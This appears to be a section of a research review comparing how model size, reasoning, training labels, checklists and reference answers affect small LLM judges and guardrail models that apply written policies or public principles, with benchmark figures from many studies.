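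A judge's weakness for fluent text matters in AI feedback because the answers it compares usually come from models. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a related weakness in judges that marked a model's answers to factual questions with and without seeing the model's reasoning. Only 23 percent of the answers were right, but Qwen3-8B approved 58 percent without the reasoning and 88 percent with it. GPT-4o's agreement with the correct marks stayed at 74 percent when it saw the reasoning, but Llama3-70B's fell from 54 to 41 percent, so size alone does not protect a judge. A weak judge's own fluent reasoning may also mislead it, though the experiment did not test that.

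The training results considerably weaken the argument that size sets the limit. After training on a few hundred ratings, the 27-billion-parameter model rejected critiques it had previously rated as excellent, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed. The remaining gap to Opus may still come from size, or from training that stopped too early.

### Studies that vary both size and reasoning

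One of the first studies of AI feedback after Constitutional AI found a larger effect from size than from reasoning. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had versions of Google's PaLM 2 model choose the better of two answers and measured how often the choice matched a person's. With a short prompt, asking the largest version to reason before choosing raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on each of three tasks: summarizing, being helpful and avoiding harm. With a detailed prompt and no worked examples, reasoning added at most 0.6 points. When the detailed prompt also included one or two examples, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.4.

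Changing the size of the judge had a much greater effect. On summaries, agreement was 62.7 percent for the smallest version, 73.8 for a middle one and 78.0 for the largest. All three probably reasoned before judging, since 78.0 is also the largest version's score with the detailed prompt and reasoning. The smallest still trailed the largest by 15 points. However, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning only on the largest version, which had little room to improve because people agree with one another about these summaries only 73 to 77 percent of the time. Reasoning might have helped a small judge more.

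Laddha and colleagues tested 13 small judges with reasoning and with only 10 tokens for a verdict, collecting 64,824 verdicts per judge in each setting. Six were more accurate with the 10-token limit: Llama-3.1-8B (by 3.1 points), Phi-4 (2.4), Qwen3-14B (1.6), Qwen3-8B (1.5), Qwen2.5-3B (0.8) and Phi-4-mini (0.6). Four of the six have at least 8 billion parameters. Reasoning rarely made a judge more accurate than the next larger model in its family.

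| Family | Smaller judge with reasoning | Next larger judge, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 76.4 | 1.7B: 84.1 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B: 86.0 | 4B: 87.6 |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 87.8 | 8B: 89.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 87.4 | 14B: 89.5 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 65.5 | 3B: 79.8 |
| Llama 3 | 3B: 81.8 | 8B: 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B: 79.9 | 3B: 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 76.9 | 7B: 77.5 |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B: 87.6 | 14B: 89.6 |

The larger judge, without reasoning, won eight of these nine comparisons. This is strong evidence that size matters below about 2 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence above that, where most of the differences are under three points. These judges also had an answer key. In the RewardBench tests by Jayarao and colleagues, where judges had no answer key, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking matched or beat Qwen3-4B without thinking in two categories.

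Reasoning mattered more when Laddha and colleagues had judges grade 80 conversations from 1 to 5. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that is the same size but trained to reason, produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.57 with those of two very large models, compared with 0.21 for plain Phi-4. But when the judges were compared with people's ratings of summaries, plain Phi-4 was slightly ahead, at 0.52 to 0.48.

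Reasoning can also make a small judge easier to sway. When a system prompt told the judge to be strict, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini lost 12 points with reasoning and just over one point without it, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 hardly changed either way. But Qwen3-4B was steadier with reasoning than without it, so the problem may be specific to Phi-4-mini rather than common to small judges.

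Small judges do worse when they have no answer key. In *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), judges marked solutions to math problems, about half of which were wrong, and weak judges approved almost everything. In algebra, Llama3.2-3B caught 3 percent of the wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B 28 percent and Qwen3-32B 52 percent. All the judges had to explain their verdicts. Turning on the longer reasoning mode raised Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy by half a point in algebra but lowered it by about four points in each of the other two subjects. Size may matter even more when the standard is complicated, such as a long charter, because *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that larger judges made better use of complex prompts.

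Bi and colleagues did get small judges to match a larger one in algebra. They gave copies of Qwen3-4B different instructions on how to reason, let them criticize one another's verdicts, and took a vote. This raised accuracy from 64 to 76 percent, the same as a single Qwen3-32B. Laddha and colleagues tried a similar debate and saw accuracy fall in every configuration. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the copies little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread. Their judges also had the answer key, which left less for them to discover by debating.

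### A floor that moves

Even if a capability floor exists, it does not correspond to a fixed number of parameters. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that reasoning mainly helped large judges, but by 2025 judges with under 2 billion parameters also benefited. Newer small models also outperform older large ones. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly, beat Qwen2.5-7B by almost seven points. Gemma3-4B marked all three kinds of math problem in *JudgeBoard* more accurately than Llama3-70B, though it did slightly worse on school science.

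The same has happened with philosophical arguments. Qwen3-4B had an error of 0.142 on LMCA, about the same as two leading models of 2024, GPT-4o (0.146) and Claude 3 Opus (0.148). Qwen 3.6-27B with reasoning had an error of 0.0997, close to Claude Opus 4's 0.099, but these two figures come from separate tests, so the comparison is only approximate.

Large judges are improving too, so the gap between them and small judges may not shrink. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that combines an enlarged LMCA with tests of consistency and decision theory. The scores of the leading companies' best models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The top score in August 2026 was 73.6, and the researchers put the ceiling at about 91 because experts' ratings are too noisy for any judge to match perfectly. Until large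 judges get close to that ceiling, small ones will have to keep improving just to stop the gap from growing.

A civic group only needs a judge that is good enough, and an inaccurate judge can sometimes train a good model. Lee and colleagues trained one model to summarize using labels from their largest judge and another using labels from their smallest. People preferred the first model's summaries to a baseline's 71 percent of the time and the second's 68 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate test, however, more accurate labels produced a significantly better model. Judging errors also do fairly little harm in summarization. A judge that overrates fluent writing, or always overlooks the son's friends, has a consistent bias, and collecting more labels does not remove that bias from the reward.

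## The view that small judges should answer directly, with better training or criteria

A judge may be able to apply a principle but lack information about what the people who wrote it meant. The group that wrote the rule against lecturing parents may have agreed that one sentence of warning is fine but three paragraphs about trust are not. No judge of any size can work that out by reasoning. It will pick a meaning of "lecture" and write a plausible case for it. A few dozen labeled examples would show what the group meant, and one line on a checklist might too.

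The best argument for letting small judges answer directly is that a group of people can settle what a principle means once, in advance, through labels or written criteria, while a reasoning judge has to interpret it again for every verdict. If this is right, a small judge trained on good labels or given good criteria should do about as well without reasoning as with it.

### Training on labeled policies

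Much of the evidence comes from guardrail models, which read a chatbot's conversation and a written policy, then report whether the chatbot broke a rule. These models must apply rules that someone else wrote, although they do not choose between two answers.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as a ban on offering discounts. They used language models to expand these to 5,000 rules, then combined them into 40,000 policies, each with a simulated conversation. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. Half of its policies have at least ten rules. In one test case, a gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointments. A user asks for morning slots if a certain member is training on August 15, and for afternoon slots otherwise. The chatbot offers 9 and 10 a.m., which reveals that the member is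 training that day.

Hoover and colleagues trained the resulting judge, DynaGuard, on these conversations and an equal number of ordinary safety examples, then added a round of reinforcement learning. A third of the examples included written reasoning, so DynaGuard can answer directly or reason first. The version with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 73.1 on DynaBench with reasoning and 72.5 without. A difference of 0.6 points on 543 conversations could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard was built on, scored 60.7 even when prompted to reason, so training helped far more than reasoning did.

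But DynaGuard had practiced reasoning in training, which may have improved its direct answers too. A second experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B separates the two better. WildGuard, in the last column, tests whether a judge recognizes harmful answers.

| Training given to Qwen3-4B | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| DynaBench policies, labels only | 75.9 | 53.2 |
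| DynaBench policies, labels and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Safety examples, labels and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 79.6 |

On DynaBench, a judge trained on labels alone did as well as one trained on labels with reasoning. The test rules were new but similar in kind to the training rules, mostly instructions a business might give its chatbot. WildGuard was less familiar, because the DynaBench policies contain no list of safety harms, and the judge trained to reason did almost 15 points better on it. So labels seem to be enough for familiar kinds of rule, while training in reasoning helps with unfamiliar ones. The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker, because only the reasoning judge also had reinforcement learning, on 11,000 examples, which may account for part of the gain.

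The last row shows that reasoning does not make up for training on the wrong examples. A judge trained to reason about safety scored 33.3 on DynaBench, less than half the score of the judge trained only on labels for the right kind of policy.

Labels did not eliminate errors. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard was wrong on 73 percent of the test cases that depended on factual knowledge, 61 percent of those with multi-clause rules and 53 percent of those that required counting. The errors on multi-clause rules matter most for public principles, which often pack several requirements into one sentence.

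### Reasoning about the wrong question

Reasoning can also make a judge much worse. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained judges on about 127,000 examples of three fixed tasks: spotting harmful requests, spotting harmful answers and recognizing refusals. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the correct label. On these tasks, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with the reasoning averaged an F1 of 83.3, compared with 67.5 for one trained only on labels from the same collections. However, training on labels from the largest collection alone produced 78.9, so the comparison with 67.5 probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning.

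When Hoover and colleagues ran GuardReasoner on DynaBench, it scored 51.1 answering directly and 22.0 with reasoning. On six ordinary safety tests, reasoning had raised its average from 75.1 to 81.5.

The most likely explanation is that GuardReasoner had learned to reason about harm. Giving a customer a discount harms nobody, so a judge that reasons about harm will pass the conversation even when the discount clearly breaks the policy. Answering directly leaves less room for this habit. The prompt may also have contributed, because Hoover and colleagues had to replace GuardReasoner's usual question about harm with one about policy violations, and a judge that writes several paragraphs has more chances to return to its old format. DynaBench's long policies and conversations were also unfamiliar, but GuardReasoner received them whether it reasoned first or answered directly, so they cannot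 explain the drop on their own.

Training in reasoning helped Qwen3-4B with unfamiliar material but hurt GuardReasoner, because the two models learned to reason about different things. In DynaGuard's sample reasoning, the model quotes a rule, considers whether it applies to the conversation, and then checks what the chatbot did. This procedure works for any rule, but GuardReasoner learned to search for harm, which works only for rules about harm.

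Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety data, one on labels alone and the other on labels plus reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On custom policies that neither had seen, the label-only judge averaged an F1 of 84.5 and the reasoning judge averaged 87.8.

Nearly all of that gain came from one of the two test sets. On policies about topics like financial and tax advice, the two judges scored 87.1 and 87.6. The other set includes policies that contradict ordinary safety rules, such as by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The reasoning judge scored 88.2 on that set, and the label-only judge scored 81.8. Reasoning apparently helps a judge follow a policy that conflicts with its training. A patients' association that wants frank answers about drug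 doses might well write such a policy.

The experiment also suggests a compromise, which is to train the judge on examples both with and without reasoning. A third copy trained this way scored 85.5 on custom policies when it answered directly, one point more than the judge trained only on labels, and 86.8 when it reasoned. Another copy, trained to give its reasons in a single sentence, matched the full reasoning judge on ordinary safety tests but scored only 85.4 on custom policies.

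One result counts against relying on labels. A judge trained on only 500 reasoned examples scored 86.4 on custom policies, almost two points more than the judge trained on labels from the whole collection. If a group can collect only a few hundred examples, attaching reasons to them may be worthwhile.

### Whether a direct judge reads the policy

A judge can score well by learning what violations usually look like, without relying much on the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, which had no special training as a judge, did so in 64 percent, and in 82 percent with thinking on.

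The 64 percent may overstate Qwen3-4B's performance without thinking, because it missed many violations to begin with, and a judge inclined to say "safe" scores well on this test. The 82 percent does not have this problem, because the thinking judge found violations about as well as DynaGuard when both had the complete policy (an F1 of 55.1 against 56.6). The difference between them after the deletion therefore suggests that the thinking judge relied much more on the written rules. Reordering the rules, which should change nothing, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent but left the thinking judge's at about 77.

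A judge that goes by its general sense of a violation will apply the training set's values while appearing to apply the group's, which is a serious problem for a group with its own principles. But the fault may lie in how the training examples were chosen rather than in answering directly. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) designed their examples to rule out this shortcut. Their judge, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters, reads a policy and a text, and replies with a single 0 or 1. Its training set pairs the same text with policies that contradict one another, so the judge cannot get both labels right unless it uses the wording of the policy. For example, one hate speech policy might ban slights against many groups and another only violent threats against a few, so the same insult breaks the first and not the second. Some policies differ only in that one leaves out a protected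 group.

The table gives F1 scores on texts and policies held back from training. Ethos is a hate speech collection from outside the project.

| Subject | CoPE (9B) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

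CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o in every row without writing any reasoning. But most of the test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels, which gave it an advantage. On Ethos, where it lacked that advantage, the two judges tied.

The method also depends on clear policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues required agreement of at least 0.9 on how a policy applied, and they left out criteria that involve guessing an author's intentions. Hoover and colleagues also removed ambiguous rules. These experiments show that a small judge can follow clear instructions directly, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle a principle whose meaning is in dispute.

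A group could still use Chakrabarti and colleagues' method for finding unclear wording. They had one model reword a policy without changing its meaning, and another label a set of texts under both versions. People then reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, and revised the policy until the two versions agreed. For example, the public's principle "does not lecture parents" might be reworded as "does not moralize to parents". The mother's question could well receive different labels under the two wordings, which would show the group that it had to define "lecture".

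Li and colleagues tried a method between written reasoning and answering directly. Their 4-billion-parameter judge reasons in ten internal steps that it never turns into words, then gives a verdict and identifies the broken rules by number. It was nearly as accurate as a judge using full written reasoning, so some of the benefit of reasoning may come from the extra computation and the training rather than the written text. But nobody can read the ten steps to check how the judge reached its verdict.

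### Decision models and checklists

Decision models are built to answer directly. They take a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option in one pass, without writing anything. Subramanian tested 14 of them as judges. Their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 66.6 to 84.6 percent. On each of five test sets, five of the models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 used without reasoning. Two of those five have 27 billion parameters, and the developers of the other three have not published a size, so these results do not show what a very small judge can do. Kev-4B, with 4 billion parameters, had the lowest score.

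A checklist replaces the single question "which is better?" with several yes-or-no questions about each response. Subramanian used six questions for every prompt, such as whether the response followed all the instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, wrote three to six more for each prompt without solving the problem. The decision model answered the questions separately for each response, and a program averaged the results.

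The table gives the accuracy of three decision models when they chose directly, used a checklist, or had a reference answer (a short solution written by a stronger model). Subramanian did not use reference answers on LLMBar.

| Test set and method | Kev-4B | pplx-flash (4.5B) | d1-ultra (size not published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, direct choice | 66.6 | 70.0 | 84.6 |
| JudgeBench, checklist | 68.3 | 72.3 | 84.3 |
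| JudgeBench, reference answer | 88.0 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| LLMBar, direct choice | 71.8 | 75.2 | 87.6 |
| LLMBar, checklist | 81.1 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| RewardBench 2, direct choice | 57.3 | 64.3 | 86.7 |
| RewardBench 2, checklist | 71.0 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| RewardBench 2, reference answer | 68.5 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

Checklists helped the weaker models. Four of them gained between 8 and 17 points on LLMBar, which tests instruction following, and four gained between 11 and 14 on RewardBench 2. The five strongest gained almost nothing, presumably because they already checked what the checklists covered when choosing directly.

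The kind of question mattered too. For Kev-4B, the six general questions produced nearly all of the improvement on LLMBar, but only 3 of the 14 points gained on RewardBench 2. The rest required questions written for the particular prompt. A group that uses one checklist per principle for every prompt might therefore benefit less than these figures suggest.

Qwen3.5-4B, the small judge that gained so much from thinking, is the same size as Kev-4B and from the same model family, so comparing them shows how far a checklist can replace reasoning. On LLMBar, Kev-4B with a checklist came within 4 points of Qwen3.5-4B with thinking, a difference that was not statistically significant. On JudgeBench, it was almost 16 points behind. A checklist can remind a judge to verify a calculation, but the judge still has to do the calculation. Applying a principle from the public is probably more like following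 instructions than solving JudgeBench's problems, so checklists are more promising there.

### Reference answers

The reference answers had a much larger effect on JudgeBench. GPT-5.6, with reasoning, solved each problem and wrote a short answer. The decision model then only had to check whether a response's final answer matched it. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3 and 93.4 percent, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning. Kev-4B rose from 66.6 to 88.0 percent, which was higher than its same-sized relative with thinking, but not significantly so.

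The reference helps because the hard part of the task is finding the right answer, which the reference supplies. Where many different answers are acceptable, agreement with a reference is weak evidence that an answer is good. One part of RewardBench 2 tests precise instructions, such as leaving out a certain letter, which many good answers could satisfy. Kev-4B scored 50 percent there with a checklist and 28 percent with a reference, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. Over the whole of RewardBench 2, eleven of the 14 models did worse with a reference than with a checklist.

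The mother's question about her son's messages has no final answer to check replies against. If the group wrote a reference reply that resembled answer B, a judge might mark down a third reply that suggested a monitoring app the son knows about, even if most members would have liked that reply. If members were divided between A and B, a single reference would leave out the minority's view.

The group could write one reference for each side and record how many members supported it. A judge would then match each answer to a side, and the recorded split would determine the label. But someone would have to poll the members on every prompt, which is impossible for the 180,000 prompts that Constitutional AI used. A more practical reference is a ruling on a past case, for example that a single sentence about trust does not count as a lecture. It clarifies what a word means without specifying the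 whole answer, and it can apply to thousands of prompts. None of these experiments tested such rulings.

### Where the large model went

An obvious objection is that these small judges depend on large models that do their work out of sight. The objection is largely correct.

| Aid | What larger models supplied | When they have to run |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard's training data | Labels from GPT-4o; reasoning from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Once, before training |
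| CoPE's training data | Labels from a GPT-4 tool that reasons in several passes; rewordings from Claude 3 Opus | Once, before training |
| Reasoned examples in *Safety Through Reasoning* | Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters | Once, before training |
| Training data for the judge with ten internal steps | Reasoning from Qwen3-32B | Once, before training |
| Subramanian's checklists | Questions from Claude Haiku 5.5 | Once per prompt |
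| Subramanian's reference answers | Solutions from GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Once per prompt |

In CoPE, a judge that never reasons learned from labels that a larger model produced by reasoning. The method therefore still relied on both size and reasoning, but only to prepare the training data.

For a group with little money, it matters a great deal when the large model has to run. CoPE's developers ran theirs before training and then released the judge, so anyone can now use it on a new policy without paying for GPT-4. Reference answers don't bring that saving, because the large model has to write one for each new prompt. One reference can serve many answers to the same prompt, and it served sixteen in another of Subramanian's tests. But in Constitutional AI, each prompt has only two answers and needs one comparison, so a group would have to run the large model as often as if it were the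 judge.

The large model does not always need to be able to do the small judge's whole task. Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o label each conversation one rule at a time, because models judge single rules more reliably, and then combined the results. DynaGuard learned to apply the whole policy at once. A small judge with thinking on might be able to produce the single-rule labels itself, making a larger model unnecessary, but this has not been tried.

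Labels from a large model also reflect its interpretation of the principle. If GPT-4o labels any mention of trust as a lecture, the small judge will learn to do the same, and the data will never include the group's own view. People can supply the labels instead. The 27-billion-parameter judge of philosophical arguments closed about half of its gap to Claude Opus 4.8 after training on a few hundred ratings by human experts. Only the members of a civic group know what they meant by "lecture", and they could label that many answers in a few evenings.

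## Whether the gain holds for policies and contested principles

Most of the large gains from reasoning came on mathematics, code and other questions whose answers a judge can work out. Nuanced principles are hard instead because of unclear terms, many rules or real disagreement. If reasoning can substitute for size, it should help a small judge with these difficulties too.

### Terms that need interpreting

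The Safety category of RewardBench tests whether a judge can tell which requests a model should refuse and which it should help with. The judge has to decide what counts as harmful and what counts as a proper refusal, with nothing to calculate. Jayarao and colleagues ran their three Qwen3 judges on this category in several ways.

| Judge | Direct | Thinking | Seven worked examples | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
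| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.8 | 48.1 | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 95.3 |

Thinking brought the 1.7-billion-parameter judge level with the 4-billion-parameter judge answering directly on Chat Hard, but on Safety it added only 0.1 points and left the smaller judge 12.5 points behind. A written rubric closed the whole gap. Even worked examples in the prompt did better than thinking at every size.

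Jayarao and colleagues write that the rubric wins on Safety across model sizes, but their own figures show that it lowered the smallest judge's score by almost four points. A judge apparently needs a certain level of ability before it can use a rubric.

The rubrics specified what a correct refusal should contain and penalized hedging, amplifying harmful content, and refusing safe requests. Because Jayarao and colleagues prepared a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, the rubrics may have come close to giving the judge the standard that the benchmark's creators used to choose the right answers. The direct and thinking judges had to infer that standard, so the result supports the view that small judges need better criteria more than they need reasoning. But the main results do not include a judge that used both a rubric and thinking, so they do not show whether reasoning helps once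 a judge has the criteria.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of questions. They ran Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger judges also had less to gain, because they already did well without reasoning.

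Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and describe three patterns:

- Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a solution.
- It made no difference when the better answer was obvious on the surface.
- It did harm when the judge widened the question and brought in considerations that had nothing to do with it.

The third pattern is a danger for a judge that has to apply someone else's principle. With the mother's question about her son's messages, a judge that reasons at length might start to weigh the cost of the monitoring app, or whether teenagers spend too long on their phones, though the principle mentions neither. Still, these patterns come from reading examples, so they suggest an explanation but don't test it.

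*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests a judge on written principles with reasoning switched on and off, which is closer to what a civic group needs to know. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. One principle, for example, is that answers with an encouraging and helpful tone should get higher scores. They used 150 of the principles to train a judge with 8 billion parameters and kept 50 for a test in which the judge ranks a list of answers by how well each follows the principle. Four large models produced the correct rankings, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that two people had also accepted.

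The trained judge put 81.9 percent of pairs in the right order when it reasoned and 73.9 percent when it did not. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, scored 82.5 percent, so reasoning closed 93 percent of the gap between them. Reasoning added 14 points on mathematics prompts and 7 on safety prompts, where it had done little for the judges without a rubric. A plausible reading is that reasoning helps with terms like "encouraging" as long as the judge has a standard to reason from.

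The 93 percent is probably too high, though. Yu and colleagues trained the judge to reason every time, so it had no training in answering directly when they switched the reasoning off. The direct judges that did well on written policies, such as DynaGuard, had been trained to answer directly. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four models that set the correct rankings, which may have raised its score. The principles were deliberately clear and specific, unlike "does not lecture parents." In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues found that principles with ranked priorities and structured rules worked best, so a group might gain a good deal by deciding in advance whether safety outranks privacy.

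### Small models criticizing answers

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, a model also has to interpret principles as it criticizes and rewrites its own answer. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried this with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered the models so they wouldn't refuse requests, then gave them 90 harmful prompts. The two models based on Llama 3.1 made their answers much less harmful. The one trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's text did better, even though it scored well below ordinary Llama on tests of general knowledge.

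Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to recognize harm in their own answers, and some of their criticisms suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Qwen2.5 scored between 67 and 88 percent on multiple-choice questions about different kinds of safety, but when asked an open question about whether a described action was wrong, it almost always answered no. It seems to have kept the relevant knowledge but failed to use it on open questions. A judge that picks between (A) and (B) has the easier format, but it may lose some of that advantage if it first writes a free-form critique. However, the alteration damaged Qwen2.5 more than the Llama models, so an unaltered judge might not have this problem.

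*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the method to a single small model, Llama 3-8B. Harmlessness improved by 40 percent and helpfulness fell by 9 percent, but the model also showed signs of collapse, in which a model gets worse by learning from its own flawed output. The paper recommends having a more advanced model check the rewritten answers before training, but that requires the large model that a group with little money was trying to avoid.

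### Many rules at once

When a principle contains several rules, one answer may be better than another on one rule and worse on a different one. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from such conflicts. Each of its 425 items has an image, a question about the image and two answers. Human annotators compared the answers on up to five criteria, such as completeness, factual accuracy and clarity. In most items, they preferred one answer on some criteria and the other on the rest.

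The judge evaluates one criterion at a time. Xiong and colleagues count how often it gets every criterion right for an item, how often it gets both sides of a conflict right, and how often it detects a conflict, meaning that it picks different winners for at least one pair of conflicting criteria. For the 299 open-ended items, the table lists the score without thinking, followed by the score with thinking.

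| Judge | All criteria right | Conflicts matched | Conflicts noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 23.4 → 25.1 | 25.0 → 32.3 | 44.7 → 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4 → 24.8 | 18.4 → 37.3 | 34.5 → 66.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 29.4 → 30.4 | 35.9 → 33.7 | 61.7 → 64.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.4 → 29.1 | 40.3 → 40.1 | 68.9 → 68.0 |

Without thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B missed the conflict about two thirds of the time. It seems to have chosen an overall winner and then marked it as better on every criterion. That explains why it matched only 18 percent of conflicts, when tossing a coin for each criterion would match 25 percent. With thinking, it missed only a third of the conflicts.

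In matching conflicts, thinking closed 86 percent of the gap between the two Qwen judges and 67 percent of the gap between the two InternVL judges. It barely changed the larger judges' results on these items, so the gap narrowed because the small judges improved. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can replace size on a nuanced standard, and it fits the argument that a small judge fails when it has to keep several considerations apart.

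The gains were smaller on the stricter measure, which requires a judge to get every criterion right. Thinking closed 53 percent of the Qwen gap and 28 percent of the InternVL gap. Even the best of the 25 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, got every criterion right on only 33 percent of the open-ended items.

The prompt required every judge to write a detailed justification before its verdict, so the comparison shows what long reasoning adds to short reasoning rather than to a direct verdict. The two versions of each Qwen judge were also trained differently, whereas InternVL is a single model whose thinking can be turned on or off. The smaller InternVL gains are therefore the better guide to the effect of thinking alone.

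Asking about one criterion at a time also mattered. When Xiong and colleagues put all the criteria into one prompt, the share of conflicts that GPT-4o matched on open-ended items fell from 45 to 26 percent. GPT-5's share rose from 39 to 44 percent, so the effect depends on the model. But across four models and both halves of the test, judges noticed fewer conflicts with the combined prompt in seven of the eight comparisons. A group with a small judge would probably do best to ask about each rule separately. It would then have to decide how to combine the answers, which Multi-Crit does not test.

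A group that prefers to train a direct judge on labels would need labels that record a verdict on every rule, because learning which answer people prefer overall does not teach a judge which rule each answer breaks. Xiong and colleagues tested three existing judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, mostly on overall preferences. On open-ended items, the original model matched 17 percent of conflicts, and the trained judges matched 8, 18 and 20 percent.

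### Judges trained to read policies

OpenAI has released two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, that reason from whatever written policy a user supplies. In the test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a model receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if it classifies the text correctly under all of them. This keeps scores low. For example, a judge that was right 85 percent of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44 percent of the time.

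| Model | All policies right |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (general-purpose) | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2 |

The 20-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 Thinking, a result OpenAI calls especially surprising given the model's small size. Training was mostly responsible for this result, adding 11.5 points to the smaller model and 13.8 to the larger one. A sixfold increase in size added 0.4 points without the training and 2.7 with it. This is strong evidence that size does not set the limit on performance, at least within this range.

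The test is weaker evidence that reasoning helps, because all six models reason and OpenAI reports no result for the same models answering directly. It also uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, which may have favored models OpenAI had trained for this kind of work. On ToxicChat, a public test where the models had only a short policy, GPT-5 Thinking scored slightly higher than both.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat the gpt-oss-safeguard models. It recommends reasoning from a policy when the rules change quickly, the subject is highly nuanced, or there are too few examples to train on. All three conditions will often apply to a civic group, which may revise a principle after every meeting and is unlikely to have tens of thousands of labels.

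*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the direct comparison that OpenAI leaves out. Its judge, AdaGuard, has 4 billion parameters and checks a user's text against a list of rules, between six and seven on average in the test. It can give every verdict directly, reason about every rule, or reason only about rules that it predicts will be hard. On rules from categories not seen in training, it reached an F1 score of 86.6 when judging directly and 88.2 in both reasoning modes. The test has more than 12,000 inputs, so the gain of 1.6 points is probably real, but it is small. A general-purpose model with 26 billion parameters scored 88.8.

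The gain from reasoning is larger than average on hard cases. Kazemi Rad and colleagues had three models judge each combination of text and rule, and counted a combination as hard when the verdicts often differed. Reasoning changed little on easy combinations. On hard ones, it raised the F1 of the model behind AdaGuard by 7 to 9 points, both before any special training and after its first stage. A second 4-billion-parameter judge, built on a different model, went from an F1 of 22 to 45 once it had completed all the training.

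Even so, reasoning turned many correct verdicts into wrong ones. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared AdaGuard's reasoned verdicts with direct verdicts from the same model on the same rules. By the end, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23 percent of the cases where AdaGuard chose to reason, and had overturned a correct one in 17 percent. For the second judge, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues, thinking rarely made a correct verdict wrong. Some of AdaGuard's reversals must be random, because two direct verdicts on a hard case can also differ. But a judge that reasons about a policy has nothing like a calculation that it can check for mistakes.

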